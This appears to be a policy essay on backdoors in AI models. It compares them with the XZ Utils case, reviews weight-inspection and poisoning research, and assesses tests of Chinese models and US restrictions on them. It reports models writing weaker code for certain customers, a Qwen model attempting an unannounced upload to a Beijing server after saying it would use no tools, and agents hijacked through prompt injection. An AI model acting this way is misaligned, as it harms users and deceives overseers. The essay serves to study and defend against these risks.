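A model's backdoor is in its weights rather than in a line of code that an inspector could find. Until recently, an inspector with only the weights could at best estimate the probability of tampering. AI agents can now do better with some backdoors that an attacker has written directly into the weights. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested an agent on models that handle both images and text. The agent could read the weights, but it could not run the models or see a clean copy. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. It also found that the altered weights favoured words such as "Safe" and suppressed alternatives such as "Unsafe", which partly reveals what the backdoor does.

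*Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's demonstration, reports that both AI auditors and simpler statistics can identify its edits. One of the two best statistics combines the sizes of three sets of weights attached to each neuron in one of the model's last layers, and looks for a neuron whose result is far from the others. However, all the edited models were variants of three originals. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) presented the threat as detectable by advanced agents, but Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that the announcement gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that a scanner that catches experimental edits may not catch an attacker who has designed around it.

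*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reported a much worse result. It gave AI models two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a larger model. One was ordinary, and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help with anything. The AI model Astra identified the backdoored adapter in 13 of 32 attempts at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, while guessing would get about 16. It did not name the trigger word or the behaviour in any of the 64 attempts. Astra had to read the weights without programming tools, which may explain much of the difference from *TrojanMaxxing*.

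The most reliable method for detecting a backdoor in a model resembles Freund's comparison of the release with the source code. Microsoft's security team advises users to compare each version of a model with the original it supposedly came from, Help Net Security reported. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to change a few of them a lot. But like a hash check, the comparison is only useful if the original is clean.

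### Intent and attribution

The XZ code was strong evidence of intent, because nobody accidentally hides a program in test files that no test uses, or redirects the function that checks login keys. Freund concluded that either Tan was directly involved or someone had severely compromised Tan's system. He thought a compromise was less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

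Another of Tan's changes was more ambiguous. When someone builds XZ, a short program checks whether the computer supports Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what software can access. Tan introduced a small typing error that made this check always fail, so XZ never used the protection. The error looks deliberate because of everything else Tan did, but programmers make similar mistakes every day.

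Most of the evidence of a backdoor in a model would resemble the typing error. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the example of a coding model that writes insecure code only for particular organisations, which can be hard to tell from ordinary error.

Suppose investigators find security flaws in 5% of the programs a model writes for most customers, but in 8% of those it writes for one ministry. With 100 programs from each group, the difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, such a gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the investigators had compared 200 customers this way, they should expect about one such gap even if the model's true flaw rate were the same for all of them. A real difference might also have an innocent cause, such as the ministry using an old programming language that the model handles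 less well. More testing can make the investigators surer that the tendency exists, but it can't show whether anyone intended it.

Software records only partly solve the separate problem of identifying the attacker. XZ's public history shows which account made each change, but The Intercept (2024) could identify the person behind the account only as "Jia Tan". Amateur investigators noticed that a few changes were stamped with a different time zone. Colomar (2024) examined these changes and concluded that they were misleading, because Tan's own actions were consistently in a zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich. China and other places use that time zone, but anyone can set a computer's clock to it. In the SolarWinds case, the US government publicly blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021, four months after the discovery.

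A model's weights don't record which account changed what, because each training step can alter nearly all of them. A developer could save a copy of the weights at every step, along with the data used, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this to need an impractical amount of storage. They add that training involves randomness, so auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

### Scope

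Freund could say almost immediately which systems were at risk. The backdoor was in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ, which had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux. It worked only on certain Linux computers, where a modification by Debian, Fedora and some others caused the SSH software to load XZ's code. Freund also attached another programmer's script for checking whether a machine was likely to be vulnerable.

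Deciding what else to distrust took longer. Delalande (2024), replying to Freund, hoped that recent changes to the Linux kernel involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. Debian shut down and rebuilt the machines it uses to build its software, in case the backdoor had spread to them.

A hash identifies exact copies of a model, even renamed ones, but not fine-tuned or compressed versions. If investigators know the trigger, they can try it on each version. They can't assume that fine-tuning has removed the backdoor, since the one in *BadNets* partly survived retraining. If they don't know the trigger, they have to rely on records of which model each version came from.

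Distilled models are a harder case because they contain none of the original's weights. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's apparently innocuous output acquires some of that model's hidden traits. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model. A distilled model from a different family would probably need training examples of the triggered behaviour to acquire the backdoor, and a backdoored model rarely produces them. One of the more successful TrojAI methods for testing with little data also suggests that distillation copies a backdoor imperfectly. According to Reese and colleagues, the method distilled several "student" models from the suspect model and looked for discrepancies, which appeared when the suspect model was poisoned.

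Investigators also have to examine what the model produced. Flaws in code written by a backdoored agent remain after the agent is removed, and in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario there are nine months of such code. An intruder may likewise have changed anything on a compromised server, but investigators can look for signs of the intrusion, whereas deliberate flaws in a model's code may look the same as accidental ones. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, so a compromised model could influence its successors.

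### Repair

Debian replaced the backdoored version of XZ with an older one, 5.4.5, on the day Freund reported the problem. The older version was not obviously safe, because it came out after Collin's last release, 5.4.1 in January 2023, when Tan was in charge of releases. Liguori (2024) warned on the same mailing list against trusting even older releases from the project's website, because Tan had the signing key and could have altered them. Programmers could at least read what had changed between versions.

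How hard it is to repair a model depends on how the backdoor got in. If an attacker edited the weights after training, the owner can restore a clean copy, as Debian did with its software. A company that offers its model only as an online service could do this for every customer at once, which is faster than persuading thousands of organisations to install a patch.

A backdoor learned from poisoned data is much harder to remove than one in ordinary software. Every later version of the model may have it, and deleting the poisoned documents doesn't change the weights the model has already learned from them. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and say defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The safe remedy is to train the model again without the poisoned data, if somebody can identify all of it. Rescorla puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds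 of millions of dollars.

An organisation might also keep using a backdoored model if it knew the trigger and could filter it out of the input. Software operators often rely on similar stopgaps while they wait for a patch. For a model, the wait could last until the developer has trained a replacement. Filtering out the exact trigger might not be enough either, because a garbled version may also activate the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner exploits this.

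### Disclosure

Freund told Debian and a private list for Linux distributors before he went public. He would normally have reported the fault to the XZ project, but the project itself seemed to be involved. Red Hat gave the backdoor a number, CVE-2024-3094, in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and CISA issued an alert, as CyberScoop reported. The number lets security scanners recognise the affected versions.

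GitHub, which hosted the project, had disabled its page by 30 March. This broke the links in Freund's report, so Patrakov (2024) posted new ones to a surviving copy. Copies of a withdrawn open-weight model would survive in the same way, and Rescorla notes that nobody can "unrelease" a model. Linux systems have an established way of sending updates to their users, but people who have downloaded a model's weights may never hear that the model has a problem.

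A vulnerability catalogue could list a backdoored model by name, version and hash, but the entry would miss fine-tuned descendants unless somebody traced them. Publishing the trigger would help other researchers confirm the finding, but it would also let anyone use the trigger against copies still in service. Software researchers often deal with this problem by waiting until a patch is ready. For a backdoored model, that could mean waiting for a new model.

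Catalogues are also poorly suited to suspicions, such as the ministry's 8% of flawed programs. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share information about threats. That would be a better place for evidence too weak to publish but that another organisation might corroborate.

### The case for extending existing practice

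Reese and colleagues think the differences are mainly of degree. They write that the risks of adopting AI models resemble cyber security risks in many respects, and that organisations should treat them the same way. They recommend that dedicated teams or a certification body test models before critical use, along with provenance checks, filters and continuous monitoring. Their recommendations cover both commercial and open-weight models, and they warn that insiders can tamper with either.

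The XZ case supports them. The backdoor stayed dormant during testing, came from a trusted source and got past the people who were supposed to review it. Investigators had to infer the purpose of at least one change from its context, and they never learned Tan's identity from the code. Software security doesn't normally give certainty, so comparisons with AI that assume it does are mistaken.

But software security works reasonably well despite these failures because people can recover from them. Within two days of the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor, Freund had shown how it got in, Debian had removed it, and scanners had an identifier to look for. With a backdoor learned in training, each of those steps might take months or fail altogether. Existing security practice is therefore well suited to preventing tampering, through signatures, access controls and records, and to limiting the damage,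 but poorly suited to working out what a backdoor does, proving it is there or removing it once it has got through.

### The argument for trusting only some suppliers

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from these difficulties. If testing can't settle whether a model is safe, they argue, the decision has to rest on who made it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. No test can show that a model has no backdoor.
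2. When tests can't clear a product, its users have to trust whoever made it.
3. Users can't trust a company that a hostile government can command.
4. Judging which companies those are requires intelligence that ordinary buyers don't have.
5. Governments should therefore use their national security powers to keep those companies' models out of important systems.

Rescorla accepts something close to the first three premises. He writes that users of an open-weight model can't really verify that it behaves correctly, even if they run it themselves, so they must trust the provider. He adds that this is awkward for American and European users, especially in national security work, because Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models. But he doesn't conclude that governments should ban those models generally. He thinks restrictions may be feasible for uses such as defence procurement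 but much harder for business as a whole, and he would prefer Western governments and companies to produce trustworthy alternatives.

The first premise is true of models and of many other products that governments use every day. Rescorla concedes in a footnote that nobody can practically inspect ordinary software to establish that it isn't malicious, and cites a lecture published in 1984 by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described an attack on the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a login program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles a new compiler. The attacker then deletes all trace of this from the source code. Anyone who uses the altered compiler to rebuild the compiler from that clean source gets another altered compiler.

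Finished computer chips are also very hard to check, since they contain billions of components. Governments still buy foreign chips and use compilers written by strangers, while excluding a few suppliers such as Huawei. The difficulty of testing can't explain these exclusions, because the products governments accept are also hard to test. The third premise has to explain them, and it needs evidence about the particular supplier.

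The second premise leaves out other ways to guard against backdoors without a test. A programmer who suspects a compiler can build the same software with an unrelated one and compare the results. Ensembles of models work in much the same way, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers for this reason. A government can then rely on the models without assuming that any particular company is honest, as long as they don't all share a backdoor.

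The third premise also does not imply that domestic suppliers are safe. SolarWinds was an American company with many government customers. Collin trusted Tan because Tan had done two years of useful work, the kind of record buyers look for in a supplier. Insiders and poisoned web pages can compromise an American model too.

A model's origin still matters for two reasons. First, a hostile state may be able to order its own companies to plant a backdoor, which spares it the risk of a break-in. Second, investigators can't establish intent or scope from a model's weights after an incident, so they need training data, internal messages and testimony from employees. A government can usually compel only companies on its own territory to provide these, and an unfriendly government may prevent a foreign company from cooperating.

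Limiting what a model can do protects against tampering by anyone. Rescorla recommends that designers of AI agents assume the model is as malicious as possible, so that the damage it can do depends mainly on the powers they give it. Microsoft advises organisations to grant agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolation, restrict their network traffic and require human approval for high-impact actions. In the Lazarus example, an agent with no access to outside servers could not download the attacker's program, whoever planted the backdoor. The same limits also help against prompt injection and unintentional errors, which are much more common than known backdoors.

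These limits make an agent less useful. They also don't help much when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a misleading intelligence assessment or flawed code that ends up in systems the model can't access. The case for excluding a supplier is strongest for this kind of work when officials can't easily check the answers against an independent source, and much weaker for a model that summarises public documents on an isolated machine.

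## What tests of Chinese models have found

None of the main public tests of Chinese models has shown a backdoor, which would be the most direct evidence for excluding a Chinese developer as a supplier. Three security companies have reported something close to one, in which some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt names a customer or group that Beijing opposes. The evidence for this behavior is fairly good for one model and weaker for others, and there is only very weak evidence that anyone planned it.

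In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an assessment of the security flaws and foreign influence that adversaries' AI systems might introduce, including possible backdoors. The plan assigned the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI published its first report on a Chinese developer in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises how three DeepSeek models compared with four American ones (three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

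CAISI tested for agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which malicious instructions divert an AI agent from its task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's training to refuse them. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On political questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

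These are good reasons to be careful with DeepSeek's models, but susceptibility to prompt injection and misuse is not a sign of a backdoor. NIST's summary lists no test for hidden triggers. The ratio of 12 is also hard to interpret without a base rate, since it could describe 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

CAISI is part of a government that promotes American AI, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The figures may still be right, and others can repeat much of the testing because DeepSeek's weights are public.

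Two later evaluations covered models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, deals with ability, censorship and popularity. The model went along with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute measured how well a newer model, Kimi K3, could carry out cyber attacks. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

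Neither evaluation reports a search for backdoors, so they leave that part of the Action Plan's question open. Agencies may have done classified tests. CAISI may also have seen little point in looking, because the TrojAI programme's detectors worked poorly on realistic backdoors in language models and a clean result would have offered little reassurance.

### Two alarms about data sent to China

Headlines about DeepSeek had already used the word "backdoor" in early 2025 to describe code on the company's website. Ivan Tsarynny, chief executive of Feroot Security, told ABC News that the site contained hidden code capable of sending users' data to China Mobile, a state-controlled telecommunications company that regulators had barred from operating in the US in 2019. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the claim, describing "what appears to be an intentionally hidden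 backdoor". It added that other experts had confirmed to the Associated Press that DeepSeek's login system was linked to China Mobile. One of them saw no data transferred during testing but thought the code was probably active for some users or some login methods.

Even if all of this is true, the code was in the website, not the model. People who used the website were sending their prompts to servers in China anyway, as the company's privacy policy stated.

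A second alarm, in October 2026, did involve a model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing the model and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), it then took an inventory of the machine it was running on and tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet access.

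Cohere found this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. A service that handles 10 million actions a week could still see 100 attempts in that time, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere said the behaviour could be a harmless leftover from training or a deliberate "call home" mechanism, and that nobody outside Alibaba could tell which.

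Most outside researchers preferred the harmless explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same anywhere, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics also complained that Cohere had looked for the cause by typing the start of a network command and letting the model finish it, which prompts the model to supply a familiar address. Cohere replied that the first attempt had happened without such prompting, and published its logs. One sceptic who studied the logs agreed that the model could produce suspicious addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

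The better explanation so far is the harmless one, that the behavior is a habit from training. A spy gains nothing from a test file, and nobody has identified a trigger. But a mechanism for stealing files might well begin by checking whether it could get a connection. To investigate, researchers could put fake secrets on some of the test machines and make some look as if they belonged to an American agency. A deliberate mechanism should send the secrets or become more active on those machines, while a habit from training should do neither. Cohere sells its own models to governments and would benefit if they grew wary of free Chinese ones, although its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

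### Sensitive words in prompts to DeepSeek

The claim that Chinese models write worse code for some people began with CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company that sells protection against the kinds of attack its researchers study. It downloaded the full DeepSeek-R1 model and ran it directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

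The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and gave each one to the model with 121 versions of its background instructions. The plain version told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, such as a cyber security company based in Taiwan, that were irrelevant to the task. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second AI model then rated the security of every answer.

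With the plain instructions, 19% of R1's programs had serious vulnerabilities. According to Lawfare, the share was 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same study, so R1's rate was ordinary. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. That is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

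One comparison of this kind is weak evidence. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, and with samples of that size, a gap as large as the one between 19% and 27.2% would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The researchers had 120 altered versions to compare with the plain one, so they should expect three or four gaps that large, in either direction, even if the additions had no effect. A firmer test combines all the prompts that mention the same subject. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give the combined figures.

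The use of an AI judge to rate the code is a smaller concern. A human reviewer checked 85 answers and found that the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. If its mistakes are equally common across prompts, they tend to hide a difference between prompts. They would create a false one only if the judge were more likely to wrongly flag code that mentioned Tibet.

The researchers also asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community centre. The result looked finished but had no working login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and read users' data. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. For a financial institution in Tibet, R1 produced code that was not valid in its programming language, along with a statement that the code followed best practice.

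R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal must come from the model's weights. The term makes the behaviour sound more sinister than it is, since the user sees the refusal immediately.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek probably added political training to comply. The model may then have learned to associate certain names with bad things in general, and bad code may be one result. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered in early 2025 when models they had trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. CrowdStrike's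 explanation requires the reverse effect, of political attitudes on code, which its study doesn't test.

### Code for the US government

Booz Allen Hamilton, a large American government contractor, studied prompts that named American customers instead of banned topics. For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), it tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. It compared the code each model wrote for a US federal agency with the code it wrote when the prompt named no customer.

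Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba, had a vulnerability score 130% higher when the customer was the federal agency. The scores of two other Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, rose much less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. The score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 didn't change, and the score for Claude, the American model, fell by 18%. Kimi had the lowest score overall, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. A rule based on country of origin would therefore have excluded the model that wrote the safest code in the test.

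Booz Allen advertises more than 2,800 trials, and the technical appendix to its *What's in America's Code?* counts 3,389, but the researchers scored only 1,016 of these for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 for each model, spread over several coding tasks, 27 descriptions of the customer, five longer personas and two languages. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times and gives no margin of error for any of the percentages. With so few programs, a rise of 5% or 20% could easily be due to chance. The 130% rise is harder to attribute to chance, but there is no way to tell how precise that figure is.

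Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals, but refusals can't explain all of them. About 70% of the runs have no score, yet the five models refused only 35% of the time on average (2%, 8%, 32%, 54% and 80%) even on the tasks most likely to provoke a refusal, which involved US government work against Chinese interests.

The comparison behind the 130% figure also changes both the country and the type of user, since "a United States federal agency" is both American and a government body. A model might write a more elaborate program for any government, with more features to get wrong. Comparing an American agency with a Chinese one would separate the effect of the country from that of being a government body. Booz Allen did run prompts for a Chinese central government agency, but didn't use them in the 130% figure.

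Booz Allen used a better control for refusals by writing pairs of requests that differed only in the country concerned, such as a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and the same tool for a Russian one. According to its appendix, the Chinese models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese version in all cases. This contradicts Booz Allen's own refusal rates, which were as low as 8% for DeepSeek. The models probably do refuse selectively, but not in every case.

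One example from the appendix shows how a political or safety rule could damage code without anyone intending it. The researchers asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software. In its reasoning, the model restated a rule against helping with military systems and considered whether to refuse, then wrote the program anyway. The program relied on six software packages that don't exist, and an automatic scanner found more problems in it than in any other code MiniMax wrote for a provocative request. This is only one case, but the model evidently had conflicting instructions to refuse and to help.

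Booz Allen concludes that the government should ban untrusted models from federal and critical infrastructure work. It also says it saw no model insert a backdoor and has no proof that the flaws are intentional. The company sells AI testing and technology services to the US government, and its report promotes the company's ability to evaluate foreign models.

### The same app for different customers

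The most recent comparison is also the best designed. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes tests of a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen3-Coder. Ben Luria is the chief executive of Hirundo, which sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from AI models and has customers in defence and government.

Hirundo asked the model to build a small web service on which users could sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks each finished app with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable only if it ran and one of the attacks worked, so the result didn't depend on an AI judge. Only the phrase naming the customer changed between requests. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers.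 Testing both contractors removes the main weakness of the Booz Allen comparison.

The American contractor's apps were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the absolute figures as 70% and 59%. Luria also reports that apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were still 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though that comparison used only 70 apps for each prompt.

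With 190 apps in each group, a gap as large as the one between 70% and 59% would arise by chance 2% to 3% of the time. As with CrowdStrike, there were several gaps to choose from. Four kinds of customer and two measures, hackable and leaking, allow 12 comparisons, and the three that Luria highlights don't all use the same measure or pair of customers. If the 12 were independent, the chance of at least one gap this unlikely would be about one in four. In Hirundo's favour, earlier studies had predicted the direction of the effect, so the company wasn't free to report any difference it found.

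Hirundo then edited the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. All three gaps disappeared, and the edited model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as the original. Luria overstates what is new in writing that this proves for the first time that the vulnerability is in the weights. CrowdStrike had also run its model without any outside filters, so the behaviour could only have come from the weights.

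The edit is more interesting as a clue to the cause. If removing political alignment also removes the difference in code, the two are probably connected. But editing the weights can change many things, and any substantial edit might erase a delicate effect. Hirundo could check by removing an unrelated behaviour from the same model. If the difference in code disappeared again, it would have little to do with politics.

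Luria describes the earlier findings by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors" and compares the model to a sleeper agent. Neither company claimed that its findings were evidence of backdoors. The behaviour is a backdoor if somebody put it there deliberately, and a natural trojan if not.

### Four explanations

Chance could account for most of the individual figures, but it is a less convincing explanation for all three studies together, because they used different tasks and different ways of counting flaws and their results still point in the same direction. Two of the studies found the effect in Qwen3-Coder, so the evidence for that model is fairly good. It is weaker for DeepSeek-R1 and very thin for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. All three studies came from companies that sell something customers will want more if Chinese models seem dangerous, and a company that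 found no effect would have had less reason to publish. A university or government laboratory with nothing to sell could settle the matter by choosing one comparison in advance and running it on a larger scale. With about 400 apps for each customer, it would have a 90% chance of detecting a real gap between 70% and 59%.

**General weakness** explains why so much of the code is insecure. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter but Not Safer* (2026), by Veracode, which sells code scanning, ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max last of 11 models in July, with secure code on half of its tasks. The best model, from OpenAI, scored 68%. Kimi-K2.6 and another Chinese model beat several Western ones. By October the best models had reached 73% and the average was 62%, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*. A weak model should write insecure code for everyone, so weakness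 alone doesn't explain a difference between customers. It might if irrelevant words also affect weaker models more.

**A side effect of political training** fits more of the evidence. CrowdStrike found that the same subjects drew both insecure code and refusals. The flaws it describes, such as a missing login check, look like careless work. In CrowdStrike's tests, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases. Hirundo's edit removed the political alignment and the gaps together.

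Political training explains two findings less well. Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the politically sensitive requests, but its code didn't get worse for the US government, so political training doesn't always make code worse. The other finding involves a US defence contractor, which isn't a forbidden subject in the way Falun Gong is. To produce that result, the model would have to have learned a more general bias against the American military, or something else about American customers that affects its code.

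**Deliberate planting** is possible, and Booz Allen observed that many of the flaws passed ordinary code review, as a saboteur would want. But the effect would add little for an attacker. By Hirundo's figures, naming an American contractor makes 11 more apps in every hundred hackable, on top of the 59 that would have been hackable anyway. The model also leaves the Chinese contractor's apps open to American hackers most of the time. A competent saboteur could have kept the code for Chinese customers safe and avoided visibly broken programs. The effect might have been kept small to avoid detection, but by that reasoning almost any result would be evidence of planting.

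The explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could carry out:

| Experiment | If somebody planted it | If it is a side effect of political training | If the model is easily distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name customers from many countries and groups | The worst code goes to the attacker's likely targets | The worst code goes with subjects the model refuses or deflects | Any unusual customer makes the code worse |
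| Ask in Chinese as well as English | The gap is probably largest in the language the targets use | The gap is larger in Chinese for models that censor more in Chinese | The gap is similar in both |
| Test versions from before and after the political training | The gap could begin at any stage | The gap begins with the political training | The gap is there throughout |
| Give a clean model political training that includes no code | No gap appears | A gap appears | Political words have no special effect |
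| Compare the flaws themselves | The same few useful flaws keep recurring | The flaws are varied and often obvious | The flaws are the model's usual ones, but more frequent |

No single row would be decisive, because a careful attacker could imitate a side effect, but several results together could make one explanation much more likely than the others. The language experiment may be the easiest, since Booz Allen has already run its prompts in Mandarin and is still analysing the answers.

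Nous Research, a Texas laboratory, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to remove its political slant and reported that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. The retraining used 52.8 million tokens of text, a tiny fraction of the amount used in the original training, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. Nous concluded that the developer had added the slant late in training and only superficially. A laboratory could use a similar amount of text to add a slant to a clean model and then give it Hirundo's coding task. Testing versions from before and after political training is harder, because the developer must have published the earlier version or be willing to share it.

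## Excluding Chinese models in the United States

A government that excludes models by origin keeps out a model if a hostile state could give its developer orders. It does not need to know why Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American customers, or whether anybody intended it. Officials can apply such a rule before anyone has found a backdoor, which matters because backdoors are so hard to find. In doing so, they assume that developers in the excluded country are more likely than others to tamper with their models. The rule does not keep out an American model that an insider has compromised.

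Buyers must also be able to tell where a model came from. An official might use a Chinese developer's own app. An agency might download the weights and run them on American servers, or buy a product from an American company that has fine-tuned and renamed the model. Only the app routinely sends prompts to servers in China, but a backdoor in the original weights could be present in all three cases. American rules treat these cases differently, and most of the rules in force name only one developer, DeepSeek.

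### The defence and intelligence bans on DeepSeek

The first restrictions came from individual agencies. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for the armed forces, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices. Texas, Virginia, New York and Tennessee are among the states that have restricted its use in government. Banning DeepSeek from government devices stops officials from using the app on them, but it may not cover a copy of the weights on a rented server, and it doesn't bind private companies.

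Congress went further in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (in AGORA). The section gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI, or "successor" AI, from DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use covered AI in their work for the department, though the section doesn't stop them from using it for other customers. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case, such as for research, security testing or mission-critical work.

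Section 1532 makes no exception for copies on American servers, so a contractor can't comply by downloading DeepSeek's weights and cutting the machine off from the internet. Its effect on derived models is less clear, because "successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models. If an American company fine-tuned DeepSeek's weights and sold the result under its own name, a contractor could argue that the American company had developed it. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the word "successor" to raise complex questions.

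The section treats other Chinese developers more leniently. The Secretary had to consider excluding AI from any company based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, if the Secretary found that it posed a risk. The ban covers these companies' models only if the Secretary decides to exclude them, although Freshfields describes them as already covered. Without such a decision, section 1532 does not stop a defence contractor from writing code with Qwen3-Coder, the model for which there is the best evidence of worse results for American customers.

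Under AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence must write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. The wording plainly covers the chatbot, but it is less clear whether it covers weights that an agency has downloaded and built into its own software.

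### The order to civilian agencies

The broadest rule in force orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's AI products. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed it on 24 July 2026, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that the act created a council of agencies that recommends which suppliers to exclude. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. A supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can appeal against an order in the federal appeals court in Washington.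 The act also applies to suppliers that are not Chinese, and the first order under it, in September 2025, excluded a Swiss company, Acronis, from intelligence systems.

Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* interprets that phrase as including software from outside vendors. The order therefore covers DeepSeek's weights on an American server and, unlike section 1532, clearly covers an American product built on them. Read literally, it might even cover an ordinary program if DeepSeek wrote some of its code.

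The law firm Wiley, in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), explains that contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors have used or supplied. They have three business days to report any DeepSeek product they identify. A contractor will often have to rely on what its suppliers say, because it can't see which model an online service uses.

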